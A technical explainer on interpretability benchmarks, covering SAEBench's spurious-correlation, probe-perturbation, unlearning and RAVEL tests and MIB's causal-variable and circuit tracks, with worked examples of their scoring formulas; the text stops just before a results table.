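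The reversed test is still a fair test of whether an SAE separates two concepts. Because of the reversal, though, a high SCR score on Gemma-2-2B doesn't necessarily show that the SAE isolates gender. Someone who wants to remove gender bias from a hiring classifier should check whether the score measures removing gender.

The balance between the two signals also depends on the batch size used to train the probe. With a large batch size, the Gemma probe's gender accuracy was below 0.55, so there was hardly any mixture of signals. Smaller batches gave a more even mix, and SAEBench uses a batch size of 16. Karvonen and colleagues also chose pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 on both concepts.

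SCR lacks the main advantage of SHIFT as a practical method, because choosing the latents requires gender labels. Marks and colleagues had used a similar selection only as a reference point for judging human choices. Using labels is reasonable for a benchmark, whose purpose is to grade the SAE, but it means that SCR doesn't measure whether a person could understand the latents. A latent that nobody can explain counts as much as one that clearly fires on "she". In practice the difference may be small, since scores with and without an AI judge's filter for relevant latents correlated at 0.81.

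### Targeted probe perturbation

TPP needs only one label per text, while SCR needs two, which few datasets have. SAEBench applies TPP to five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of Amazon products. For each class, SAEBench trains a probe to separate texts of that class from a random mix of the others. Then, for each class in turn, it removes the top $N$ latents for that class and measures the accuracy of every probe.

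The results form a matrix. Here is a made-up example with three professions:

| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Accountant | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Attorney | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Dentist | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Removing a class's own latents lowers the accuracy of its probe by 0.20, 0.14 and 0.26, or 0.20 on average. The six drops from removing another class's latents average 0.02, mostly because the latents for accountants and attorneys overlap a little. The TPP score is the difference, 0.18.

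The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the removal of the latents for class $i$, the paper gives:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

For the example, this is −0.20 − (−0.02), or −0.18, so a good SAE would get a negative score. The software instead reports drops in accuracy as positive numbers. In a result file on Hugging Face for a Matryoshka SAE at layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, removing two latents per class lowered the intended probe's accuracy by 0.079 on average and the other probes' by 0.019, and the file gives the difference, 0.060, as the total. Chanin also defines TPP as the target's drop minus the drop of the others.

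Unlike SCR, TPP doesn't rescale its result. If half of a probe's test texts belong to its class, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A probe that starts at 0.95 can then lose at most about 0.45, so a TPP score of 0.4 is close to the maximum, while an SCR score of 0.4 is less than half of SCR's maximum.

The two tests also treat the sign of the attribution score differently. A latent with a negative score blurs the distinction the probe draws, so removing it makes the concept easier to detect. SCR ranks latents by absolute value and may remove some of these. TPP ranks them by signed value because Karvonen and colleagues want only latents that contribute to the target class. As written, though, the formula can also select a latent for legal language when the target class is dentists. Such a latent fires less on dentists' biographies and points away from the dentist probe's direction, so both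 factors in its score are negative and their product is positive. Removing it would also reduce the attorney probe's accuracy and lower the TPP score.

### Why the tests set latents to zero

Karvonen and colleagues chose zero-ablation for SCR and TPP to test completeness and isolation. Completeness means that a small set of latents contains the whole concept, and isolation means that these latents don't contain other concepts.

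Steering, which sets latents to large positive or negative values, doesn't test completeness. Suppose ten latents each add 1 to a gender probe's output on a woman's biography, and the probe predicts "woman" whenever the total is above 0. Setting one latent's contribution to −15 lowers the total to −6 and changes the prediction, although the other nine latents still carry the information. If latents are set to zero instead, the prediction changes only when all ten are zeroed.

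Isolation matters because if some of the ten latents also carry information about professions, removing them takes away part of the signal that the biased probe should be using, and the SCR score falls. In TPP, the same overlap lowers the accuracy of the other classes' probes.

SCR and TPP test the completeness of removal only for a fixed probe. A new probe trained after the removal might still detect gender in what remains. SHIFT's optional retraining step provides this kind of check, but SAEBench has no equivalent.

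Both tests add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so only the contribution of the chosen latents changes. This error can be large; in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

Adding back the error also prevents an SAE from scoring higher on SCR because it failed to represent a concept. If an SAE fails to reconstruct most of the information about gender, replacing the activation with the reconstruction alone would delete that information and raise the score. Adding back the error keeps the information in the activation, where no choice of latents can remove it, so the SAE gets a lower score.

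SCR and TPP are also fast. Their probes take the edited activations directly as input, so SAEBench can use saved activations without running the language model again. After setup, SCR takes about 6 minutes and TPP about 2 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents.

### How many latents to remove

The score depends heavily on $N$. If $N$ is too small, part of the concept survives even in a good SAE. If it is too large, a person can't reasonably inspect the latents, and the removal starts to affect other concepts. Chanin, whose audit advises against using either metric, measured both at seven values of $N$ on two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

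| $N$ | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents | TPP, 16,000 latents | TPP, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

For the smaller SAE, SCR peaks at 50 latents and then falls, probably because latents further down the list carry less of the spurious concept and more of the one the probe relies on. TPP keeps rising. At 10 latents, the target's probe loses only about four percentage points more accuracy than the others, which suggests that ten latents hold a small part of the information the probe uses to identify a profession. At 500 latents the score is near its maximum, but that is about four times the number that fire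 on an average token in this SAE, and probably too many to count as a compact representation of a concept such as "dentist".

Sources differ on the standard value of $N$. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 in SAEBench's main results, as a practical number for a person to inspect, while Chanin treats 10 as standard. In their earlier paper on erasure tasks, Karvonen and colleagues used 50 for the main figures. They increased $N$ until they saw statistically significant differences between SAEs, and larger models needed a larger $N$. This procedure favours values at which the metric appears to work, so these differences are weaker evidence than they would be if $N$ had been fixed in advance.

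In SAEBench, the relative performance of the SAE designs was similar for all values from 5 to 50 but changed at 500. Choosing between 10 and 20 therefore matters less for ranking designs than for comparing scores across papers. The smaller SAE in the table scores 0.287 or 0.363 depending on the value used.

A fixed $N$ may also put large dictionaries at a disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR scores fell with width for most designs. They suspect feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. They also considered a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but most designs still got worse with width when they varied $N$. In Chanin's figures, the wider SAE is far behind at 10 latents but has caught up by 100. It seems more likely that the wider SAE spread the concept over more latents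 than that it failed to isolate the concept, but one pair of SAEs isn't enough to be sure.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

The third removal test changes the language model's own answers. Its target is WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology.

SAEBench measures how often each latent fires on biology texts related to these questions and on ordinary Wikipedia articles. It discards latents that fire too often on Wikipedia, then selects from the rest those that fire most often on the biology texts. Whenever a selected latent fires, the test replaces its value with a negative one, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. This is a form of steering, so the selected latents don't need to hold all of the knowledge.

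Breaking a model completely would also make it fail biology questions. To rule this out, SAEBench also tests the model on four subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Both tests use only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options, so both accuracies start at 100%.

SAEBench tests 16 combinations of settings and keeps those for which accuracy on the MMLU questions stays above 99%. It then uses the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them, with a lower accuracy giving the SAE a higher score. For example, if one setting reduces WMDP-bio accuracy to 40% but MMLU accuracy to 97%, while another gives 70% and 99.5%, SAEBench rejects the first and uses the 70%.

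The MMLU condition is strict, but none of its four subjects is close to the target, so the test can't distinguish an SAE that isolates dangerous knowledge from one whose latents fire on biology in general. A model that had also lost its knowledge of photosynthesis could pass. The model might also answer incorrectly because the negative values disrupt its processing of biology texts, even if it still has the knowledge. Choosing the best of 16 settings by the same accuracies that the test reports also makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

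Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use more than one set of hazardous questions, but Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. A test can't measure forgetting if the model never knew the answers. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model with 30% accuracy can fall only five percentage points before it reaches chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using larger models or writing questions that suit smaller ones. The test also needs a chat model, while SAEBench's other tests use base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Chanin left unlearning out of the audit for this reason.

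The score also depends strongly on the SAE's layer. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. At the last of these, layer 19 in the smaller model and layer 31 in the larger, the scores were close to zero for every dictionary size. The model may have already computed its answer by then, so suppressing the latents comes too late to change it. Whatever the cause, a low unlearning score at a late layer is weak evidence about the quality of the SAE.

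## Tasks that swap one value: RAVEL and MIB's causal variables

A swapping test requires the model to give one particular new answer, while SAEBench's unlearning test only requires a wrong one. SAEBench has one swapping test, RAVEL, and MIB has a track of them.

### RAVEL and its learned mask

RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others, such as placing Paris in Japan while keeping French as its language. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. SAEBench uses only the cities (with their country, continent and language) and the Nobel laureates (with their country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate.

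To move Paris to Japan, SAEBench encodes the activation at "Paris" in one prompt and at "Tokyo" in another. It then mixes the two sets of latents:

$$h'_i = (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\,h_i^{\text{Tokyo}}, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\theta_i/T)$$

Here $m_i$ is the mask value of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta_i$ while the temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.0001. If $\theta_i$ is 0.5, the mask value is 0.62 at the start, which blends the two cities' values, and practically 1 at the end, which gives Tokyo's value alone. The change is gradual because a strict choice between 0 and 1 would provide no useful gradient. SAEBench decodes the mixed latents and puts the result into the residual stream at "Paris". The SAE and the language model stay fixed throughout.

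Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others. Half of the training examples require the target attribute to change, and the other half require another attribute to stay the same. Huang and colleagues had instead chosen SAE latents with a linear probe. The mask seems the better choice because it selects latents for changing the model's answer rather than for correlating with the country.

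### Cause, isolation and the ceiling

RAVEL gives two scores for each attribute. The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the model now gives the other entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score, called disentanglement, is the average of the two:

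$$\text{disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

Suppose the country swap succeeds on 70% of prompts about countries, and the model keeps the original language on 90% of prompts about languages and the original continent on 80% of prompts about continents. The cause score is then 0.70, the isolation score is 0.85, and the disentanglement score is 0.775.

The average makes scores look better than they are, because an intervention that changes nothing gets about 0.5, from a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of about 1. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments on Llama2-7B, with entities that the methods had not seen in training, swapping the whole vector scored 0.405 and swapping SAE latents scored 0.486, both worse than changing nothing. The best method, which was supervised, scored only 0.601.

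Karvonen and colleagues estimated how high a score could go on their version of the test by training a supervised method that learns both a rotation of the activation vector and a mask over the rotated entries. This method scored 0.87, so an SAE that scores 0.70 is a little over halfway between doing nothing and the estimated ceiling. Higher scores may be possible, since the ceiling comes from a single method, trained for ten passes through the data compared with two for the SAE masks.

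Even supervised methods fall short of 1, partly because some attributes are hard to separate in any model that has learned how they are related. Huang and colleagues found that language and continent could be separated, but all five supervised methods they tried had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The Paris example is thus one of the harder cases.

Some swaps also require contradictory facts. A city's country determines its continent, but when Paris's country is changed to Japan, RAVEL requires its continent to remain Europe. If a model computes the continent from the country in a later layer, a perfect swap of the country would also change the continent, and the isolation score would fall. A low score can therefore reflect either a poor SAE or the way the model organises its knowledge.

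SAEBench's RAVEL scores tend to be higher for SAEs with an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to represent several concepts with each active latent. High scores should also be read with caution because partly random SAEs have matched trained ones on RAVEL.

### Swapping a step in an algorithm

RAVEL swaps facts that a model has memorised. MIB's causal variable track also covers values that a model has to compute on the way to an answer. Each task specifies a hypothesised algorithm and one of its variables. Participants submit a location in the model, a featurizer for the hidden vector there, and the features that supposedly hold the variable.

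The hypothesised algorithm for addition is the one children learn at school. Given 17 + 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down 2 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 2 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. Given 30 + 47, the last digits add to 7, so the carry is 0. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer becomes 32.

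The test makes the same swap in the language model, using the submitted features in place of the carry. *MIB* calls 17 + 25 the base input and 30 + 47 the counterfactual input. The test runs the model on both, copies the chosen features from the counterfactual run into the base run, and reads the answer. An answer of 32 supports the claim that these features hold the carry. If the answer is still 42, copying the features had no effect, and if it is 77, copying them transferred the whole second sum.

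Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $H_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer to $b$ when the variable $X$ is set to the value it has for $c$. $N_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the model's answer to $b$ when the features $\Pi$ are set to the values they have for $c$. MIB discards pairs in which the model, with no values swapped, gets either input wrong.

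The meaning of an IIA score depends on the pairs used. For the carry, half of the pairs are random, and in half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer should not change. The non-random pairs always require a change. An intervention that does nothing would therefore score about 25%. One pair that requires a change is 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, where removing the carry turns 92 into 82. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so an intervention that copies the entire answer would pass too. Only pairs where the two results differ can expose that mistake, such as 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, where removing the carry gives 32 but copying the answer gives 77.

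In the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer to the base question is D, the fourth option. The counterfactual question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and its right answer is Q, the second option. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer Q.

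### Five methods for finding the features

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions in a hidden vector that best reproduce the predicted swaps. If $U$ is a matrix whose columns are $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, DAS replaces the base vector $h_b$ with:

$$h' = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_c - h_b)$$

This gives $h'$ the counterfactual's values along the $k$ directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Suppose $h_b = (3, 1)$, $h_c = (1, 5)$ and there is one direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference $h_c - h_b = (-2, 4)$ has a component of 2 along this direction, so $h'$ is $(3, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)$. Gradient descent adjusts the directions so that the language model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. MIB uses 16 directions for the carry and for the answer position, and half the width of the residual stream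 for the answer letter.

Three of the other baselines learn a mask, much as SAEBench does for RAVEL. They differ in what the mask selects from:

- The simplest masks the raw entries of the hidden vector. In the example above, it could produce only combinations such as $(1, 1)$ or $(3, 5)$, never $(4.2, 2.6)$.
- The PCA baseline masks principal components.
- The SAE baseline masks the latents of publicly available SAEs, from Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1.

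The last baseline swaps the full vector without any training. It shows how well a method can score just by finding the right token and layer, without separating the variable from the vector's other contents.

After the swap, MIB adds back the SAE's reconstruction error for the base input. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct therefore keeps its old value and may work against the swap. SAEBench's RAVEL test does not add the error back, and doing so often lowered disentanglement there by about 0.02.

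### Results on the causal variable track

The final conference version of *MIB* gives these results for Gemma-2 2B. Each entry shows the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Mask on raw entries | Mask on PCA | Mask on SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
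| Multiple choice: position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| ARC Easy: letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC Easy: position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Addition: carry | 56 (69) | 42 (56) | 39 (56) | 42 (56) | 27 (34) |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
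| RAVEL: language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |

The methods in this track differ most clearly on the answer position in the multiple-choice task. At the best layer, DAS scores 93% and the SAE 65% on Gemma-2, a gap too large to be explained by a small test set. On Llama-3.1, they score 91% and 65%. The SAE also does worse than swapping the full vector, which scores 77% on Gemma-2 and 68% on Llama-3.1. It trails the full-vector swap on ARC Easy in both models too. The full-vector swap replaces everything in the original vector, so part of the SAE's deficit may come from the old answer position surviving in the reconstruction error.

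The answer letter is a much weaker test at the best layer, where copying the full vector scores 100%, because by the late layers the last token's vector probably holds little besides the chosen letter. The average over layers distinguishes the methods because it includes layers where the vector holds both the letter and the position.

On the carry, the three masks score almost the same. At the best layer of Gemma-2, raw entries, principal components and SAE latents all score 56%, and on Llama-3.1 they score 58%, 56% and 55%. DAS does better, with 69% and 65%. An earlier version of *MIB* reported only 35% for DAS on Gemma-2, below all three masks, and described the Gemma-2 results as at chance. A 34-point change between versions suggests that these baselines depend heavily on their setup. The final version also acknowledges that the search for the best training settings was not exhaustive.

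Even the higher scores on the carry are hard to interpret. *MIB* calls them faint signs of success and suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions can capture. IIA tests the hypothesised algorithm and the featurizer together, so when every method scores low, the hypothesis may be wrong. Comparisons between methods are still meaningful, since all of them are tested against the same hypothesis.

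RAVEL scores in MIB are not comparable with those in SAEBench because MIB doesn't restrict the test to the cities on which the model is most accurate, and half of its counterfactual inputs are Wikipedia sentences that don't prompt for an attribute. For half of MIB's base prompts, the correct answer after the intervention is the original one, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%. The SAE's 56% on countries is only about six points above that baseline.

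Indirect object identification has a different metric. MIB ran this task only on GPT-2 Small, on four attention heads that earlier work had identified. The algorithm predicts how strongly the model prefers the indirect object to the subject, measured as the difference between their logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities):

$$\text{difference} = 0.069 + 2.018\,P + 0.687\,K$$

$P$ is 1 if the signal about the subject's position matches the sentence and −1 if a swap has reversed it. $K$ does the same for the subject's name. Reversing $P$ should lower the difference from 2.77 to −1.26, so the model should then favour the wrong name. The score is the mean squared error of such predictions, and lower is better:

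| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask on raw entries | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask on PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The methods barely differ on position. For the name, even the best error, 2.08, corresponds to a typical miss of 1.44. That is larger than the change in the difference that reversing the name signal should produce, which is 1.37. Some of this error may come from the algorithm, since it predicts the same value for every sentence.

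### SAE latents and raw dimensions

*MIB* concludes that SAE features are no better than the raw entries of hidden vectors, and the published figures strongly support this. It tested both on 16 combinations of model and variable. Averaged over layers, SAE features score lower in 15 combinations and tie in one, the carry variable on Gemma-2. At the best layer, they score higher in only two, both on RAVEL and both by one point.

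Both methods learn their masks from the same labelled pairs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the SAE mask has many more entries to choose from, and the multiple-choice task provides only about 100 training examples. The shortage of examples can't fully explain why the SAE trails, since it also trails on most of the RAVEL comparisons, where MIB trained on 30,000 examples. Like the other labelled tests, this one covers only concepts that someone chose in advance.

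The comparison between SAEs and DAS is less even. DAS learns its directions from the same variable MIB scores it on, whereas an SAE's dictionary is fixed before anyone has named the variable. The earlier version of *MIB* therefore treats DAS as a ceiling for unsupervised methods. A high DAS score shows that some set of directions controls the answer as predicted, but not that DAS could have been used to discover the variable. Someone looking for unknown concepts in a model would need a method that doesn't require the variable in advance.

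DAS has to perform on test pairs that it did not see in training, so it can't just memorise the answers. It also can't do arbitrary computation, because it can only choose directions. MIB's rules don't impose this second limit, so a submitted featurizer can be any invertible function, including a nonlinear one.

### How a flexible featurizer can supply the algorithm

If a featurizer can be arbitrarily complex, the IIA could be perfect even when the model has no carry variable, because the featurizer could do the addition itself. A language model normally produces a different hidden vector for every prompt, so the featurizer could identify "17 + 25" from the vector, compute the carry and write it into one feature. After the swap, the inverse of the featurizer would only have to return a hidden vector that makes the remaining layers answer 32. This could be a vector that the model never produces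 by itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this argument. Under five assumptions, there is a perfect alignment between any network and any algorithm for the task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different vectors in every layer.
3. For each output and each layer, some vector in that layer produces the output.
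4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. These conditions are weak, so a perfect IIA means very little when the featurizer is unrestricted.

The proof shows only that such a featurizer exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using invertible neural networks of up to eight layers on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. The answer is B in "A and B ... A gave to" and A in "A and B ... B gave to", so swapping the order should reverse the answer.

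The featurizers reached a perfect IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the largest model, the eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. This is strong evidence that a high score can come from the featurizer rather than the model. Featurizers that rotate the vector, as DAS does, came close to a perfect IIA only on the fully trained model. Their scores still sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned a little of the task too.

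Flexible featurizers can also hide where a variable is. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to compare two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. IIA fell substantially in the third layer with linear featurizers but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear ones, so the nonlinear scores didn't show where the variable was. This is a serious problem for MIB's causal variable track, whose purpose is localisation.

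### What the nonlinear gains in the shared task may mean

In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, one team entered the causal variable track and submitted two methods. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear projections, with substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear activation functions or small neural networks during training. The methods may have found variables that DAS misses because the model stores them nonlinearly, as *MIB* suggested for the carry. Or the more flexible projections may have learned part of the task themselves. The gains in IIA alone don't show which explanation is right. Keeping the projection low-dimensional limits how much information a swap can move, but it doesn't limit the complexity of the computation that produces that information.

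One way to address the problem is to test featurizers on data that differ from the training data in a relevant way. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear featurizer on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed and the IIA was low. Ordinary held-out data did not reveal this failure, because the featurizers generalised to new sentences with familiar names. MIB's private test for indirect object identification uses new names and objects, so it includes this stronger check.

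The current data don't allow such a check for addition. The carry depends only on the two last digits, which have 100 possible combinations, and the training set has 34,400 addition problems. A flexible featurizer could learn all 100 combinations and still do well on new sums. The carry is also the variable for which *MIB* expresses the most hope that nonlinear methods will help, so a large gain there would need other supporting evidence.

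Another reply is to limit the featurizer. Sutter and colleagues advise using a linear one if there is reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and they note that researchers never resolved the same dispute about probes. A linear limit would also exclude variables the model stores nonlinearly, which other researchers have found evidence for.

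A practical compromise is to train the same featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights and see how much of the score remains. If it gets 90% on the trained model and 85% on the random one, most of the score comes from the featurizer. None of MIB's five baselines for this track provides this comparison. The comparison matters less for the SAE baseline, because only the mask is trained on the variable, so the SAE is far less able to supply the algorithm.

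## Tasks that cut the model down to a circuit

MIB's circuit track keeps only the part of a model that a method picked out for a task, overwrites the rest of the internal state, and checks whether the model still scores the right answer above wrong ones.

### Keeping the circuit and overwriting the rest

MIB treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads (which move information between tokens) and the MLPs (which process each token's vector separately). An edge connects two nodes if the second reads what the first has written to the residual stream. An interpretability method scores every edge by its importance to the task. MIB then keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to a fraction $k$ of the total, as the circuit. It replaces the activation on every other edge with its value on a counterfactual input.

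In one prompt for indirect object identification (IOI), Nick and John visit a car dealership together, and the text ends with "Nick offered a nail to". The right answer is "John". The counterfactual has "Bob" in place of the second "Nick", so neither Nick nor John is now the better answer. Suppose the full model's logit for "John" is 3.0 higher than its logit for "Nick". If MIB replaces every edge, the model in effect reads the sentence about Bob, and the difference is 0. If it keeps a circuit and the difference is 2.4, the circuit has preserved 80% of the model's preference. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

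$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. Faithfulness has no upper limit. Some attention heads in GPT-2 lower the right name's logit, so a circuit that leaves them out might reach a logit difference of 4.5, for a faithfulness of 1.5.

### How the counterfactual defines the task

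*MIB* acknowledges that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. The original and counterfactual sentences about the car dealership both introduce Nick and John, and both need a name at the end. The parts of the model that represent these facts have much the same values in both runs, so overwriting them changes little. The circuit therefore needs only the parts that use the repetition of "Nick". If the counterfactual were about Max and Fred, the circuit would also have to carry the names.

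In arithmetic, the counterfactual for "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" can be "The sum of 42 and 29 is:". Both are additions, so a circuit can score well without the parts that recognise which operation to perform. A small circuit for addition may therefore be only a fraction of what the model uses to add. MIB assigns each prompt a fixed counterfactual so that it tests every method on the same version of the task.

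The choice of $m$ also narrows the task. Llama-3.1 8B's most likely next token is the right name on only 71% of the IOI prompts, but the model always ranks the right name above the wrong one. MIB measures only this preference, so the circuit doesn't have to explain why the model's top prediction is sometimes a different word.

### Circuit size and the two areas

A comparison at a single circuit size would depend on which size was chosen. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and summarises the resulting curve with two areas:

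$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better. It rewards methods for finding components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model, which means including components that hurt performance. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

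MIB also selects edges differently for the two metrics, keeping those with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. It therefore usually computes a method's CPR and CMD on different circuits.

Some methods select whole nodes, or single entries of a node's output vector (which *MIB* calls neurons), instead of edges. To compare them, MIB defines circuit size as a weighted edge count:

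$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

$N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. If an attention head has 200 outgoing edges, keeping the whole head counts as 200 edges, and keeping a quarter of its neurons counts as 50.

### What a small difference in CMD means

MIB approximates the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to $k = 0.5$ and everything at $k = 1$, where the circuit is the full model. From $k = 0.001$ to $k = 0.5$, the distance from 1 is constant, which gives an area of 0.499. From $k = 0.5$ to $k = 1$, the distance falls from 1 to 0, which adds a triangle of area 0.25 and brings the CMD to about 0.75. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75,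 so they recover almost nothing until they include most of the model.

The rule gives each size a weight equal to half the distance between its neighbours:

| Share of edges kept | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

The four smallest circuits together have a weight of 0.014. If one method recovers nothing with 1% of the edges or fewer and everything from 2% on, its CMD is 0.014. If another method matches the model perfectly at every size except 50%, where its faithfulness is 0.95, its CMD is 0.02. The second method scores worse, although its smallest working circuit is a twentieth the size of the first method's. *MIB* presents the two areas as a way to reward small size and faithfulness together, but CMD depends mostly on the circuits with 20% and 50%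 of the edges.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the same formula and point out that random orderings get a CPR of about 0.25 only because the largest circuit is the full model. The published scores for random circuits also confirm that MIB uses a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the curve that stays at zero until $k = 0.5$ would have a CMD of about 0.95.

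### Methods for scoring edges

The most direct method is edge activation patching, or exact patching. It replaces the value on a single edge with its counterfactual value, runs the model, and records how much $m$ changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. *MIB* leaves out any method that would need more than a week, so it reports exact patching results only for the smaller models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is:

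$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s output on the normal input and on the counterfactual. The second is how quickly $m$ changes with the input to $v$. The estimate is wrong if this slope isn't constant. Suppose that as an activation moves from its counterfactual value to its normal one, $m$ rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the move and then levels off. The slope at the normal value is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of 0 when the real effect is 3.

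Integrated gradients (IG) reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points along the way. MIB uses five steps. In the example, the slope is 6 in the first half and 0 in the second, so averaging over enough points gives the correct answer of 3. One variant, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two input embeddings and runs the rest of the model on the result. The other, EAP-IG-activations, blends activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Node attribution patching (NAP and NAP-IG) applies the same estimates to neurons instead of edges.

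Information flow routes (IFR) score an edge by how similar the first node's output is to the second node's input, without using counterfactuals or interventions. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over all the edges together, with penalties for changing the model's output and for keeping many edges.

### Results by task and model

*MIB* reports these CMD scores on the public test set, where lower is better:

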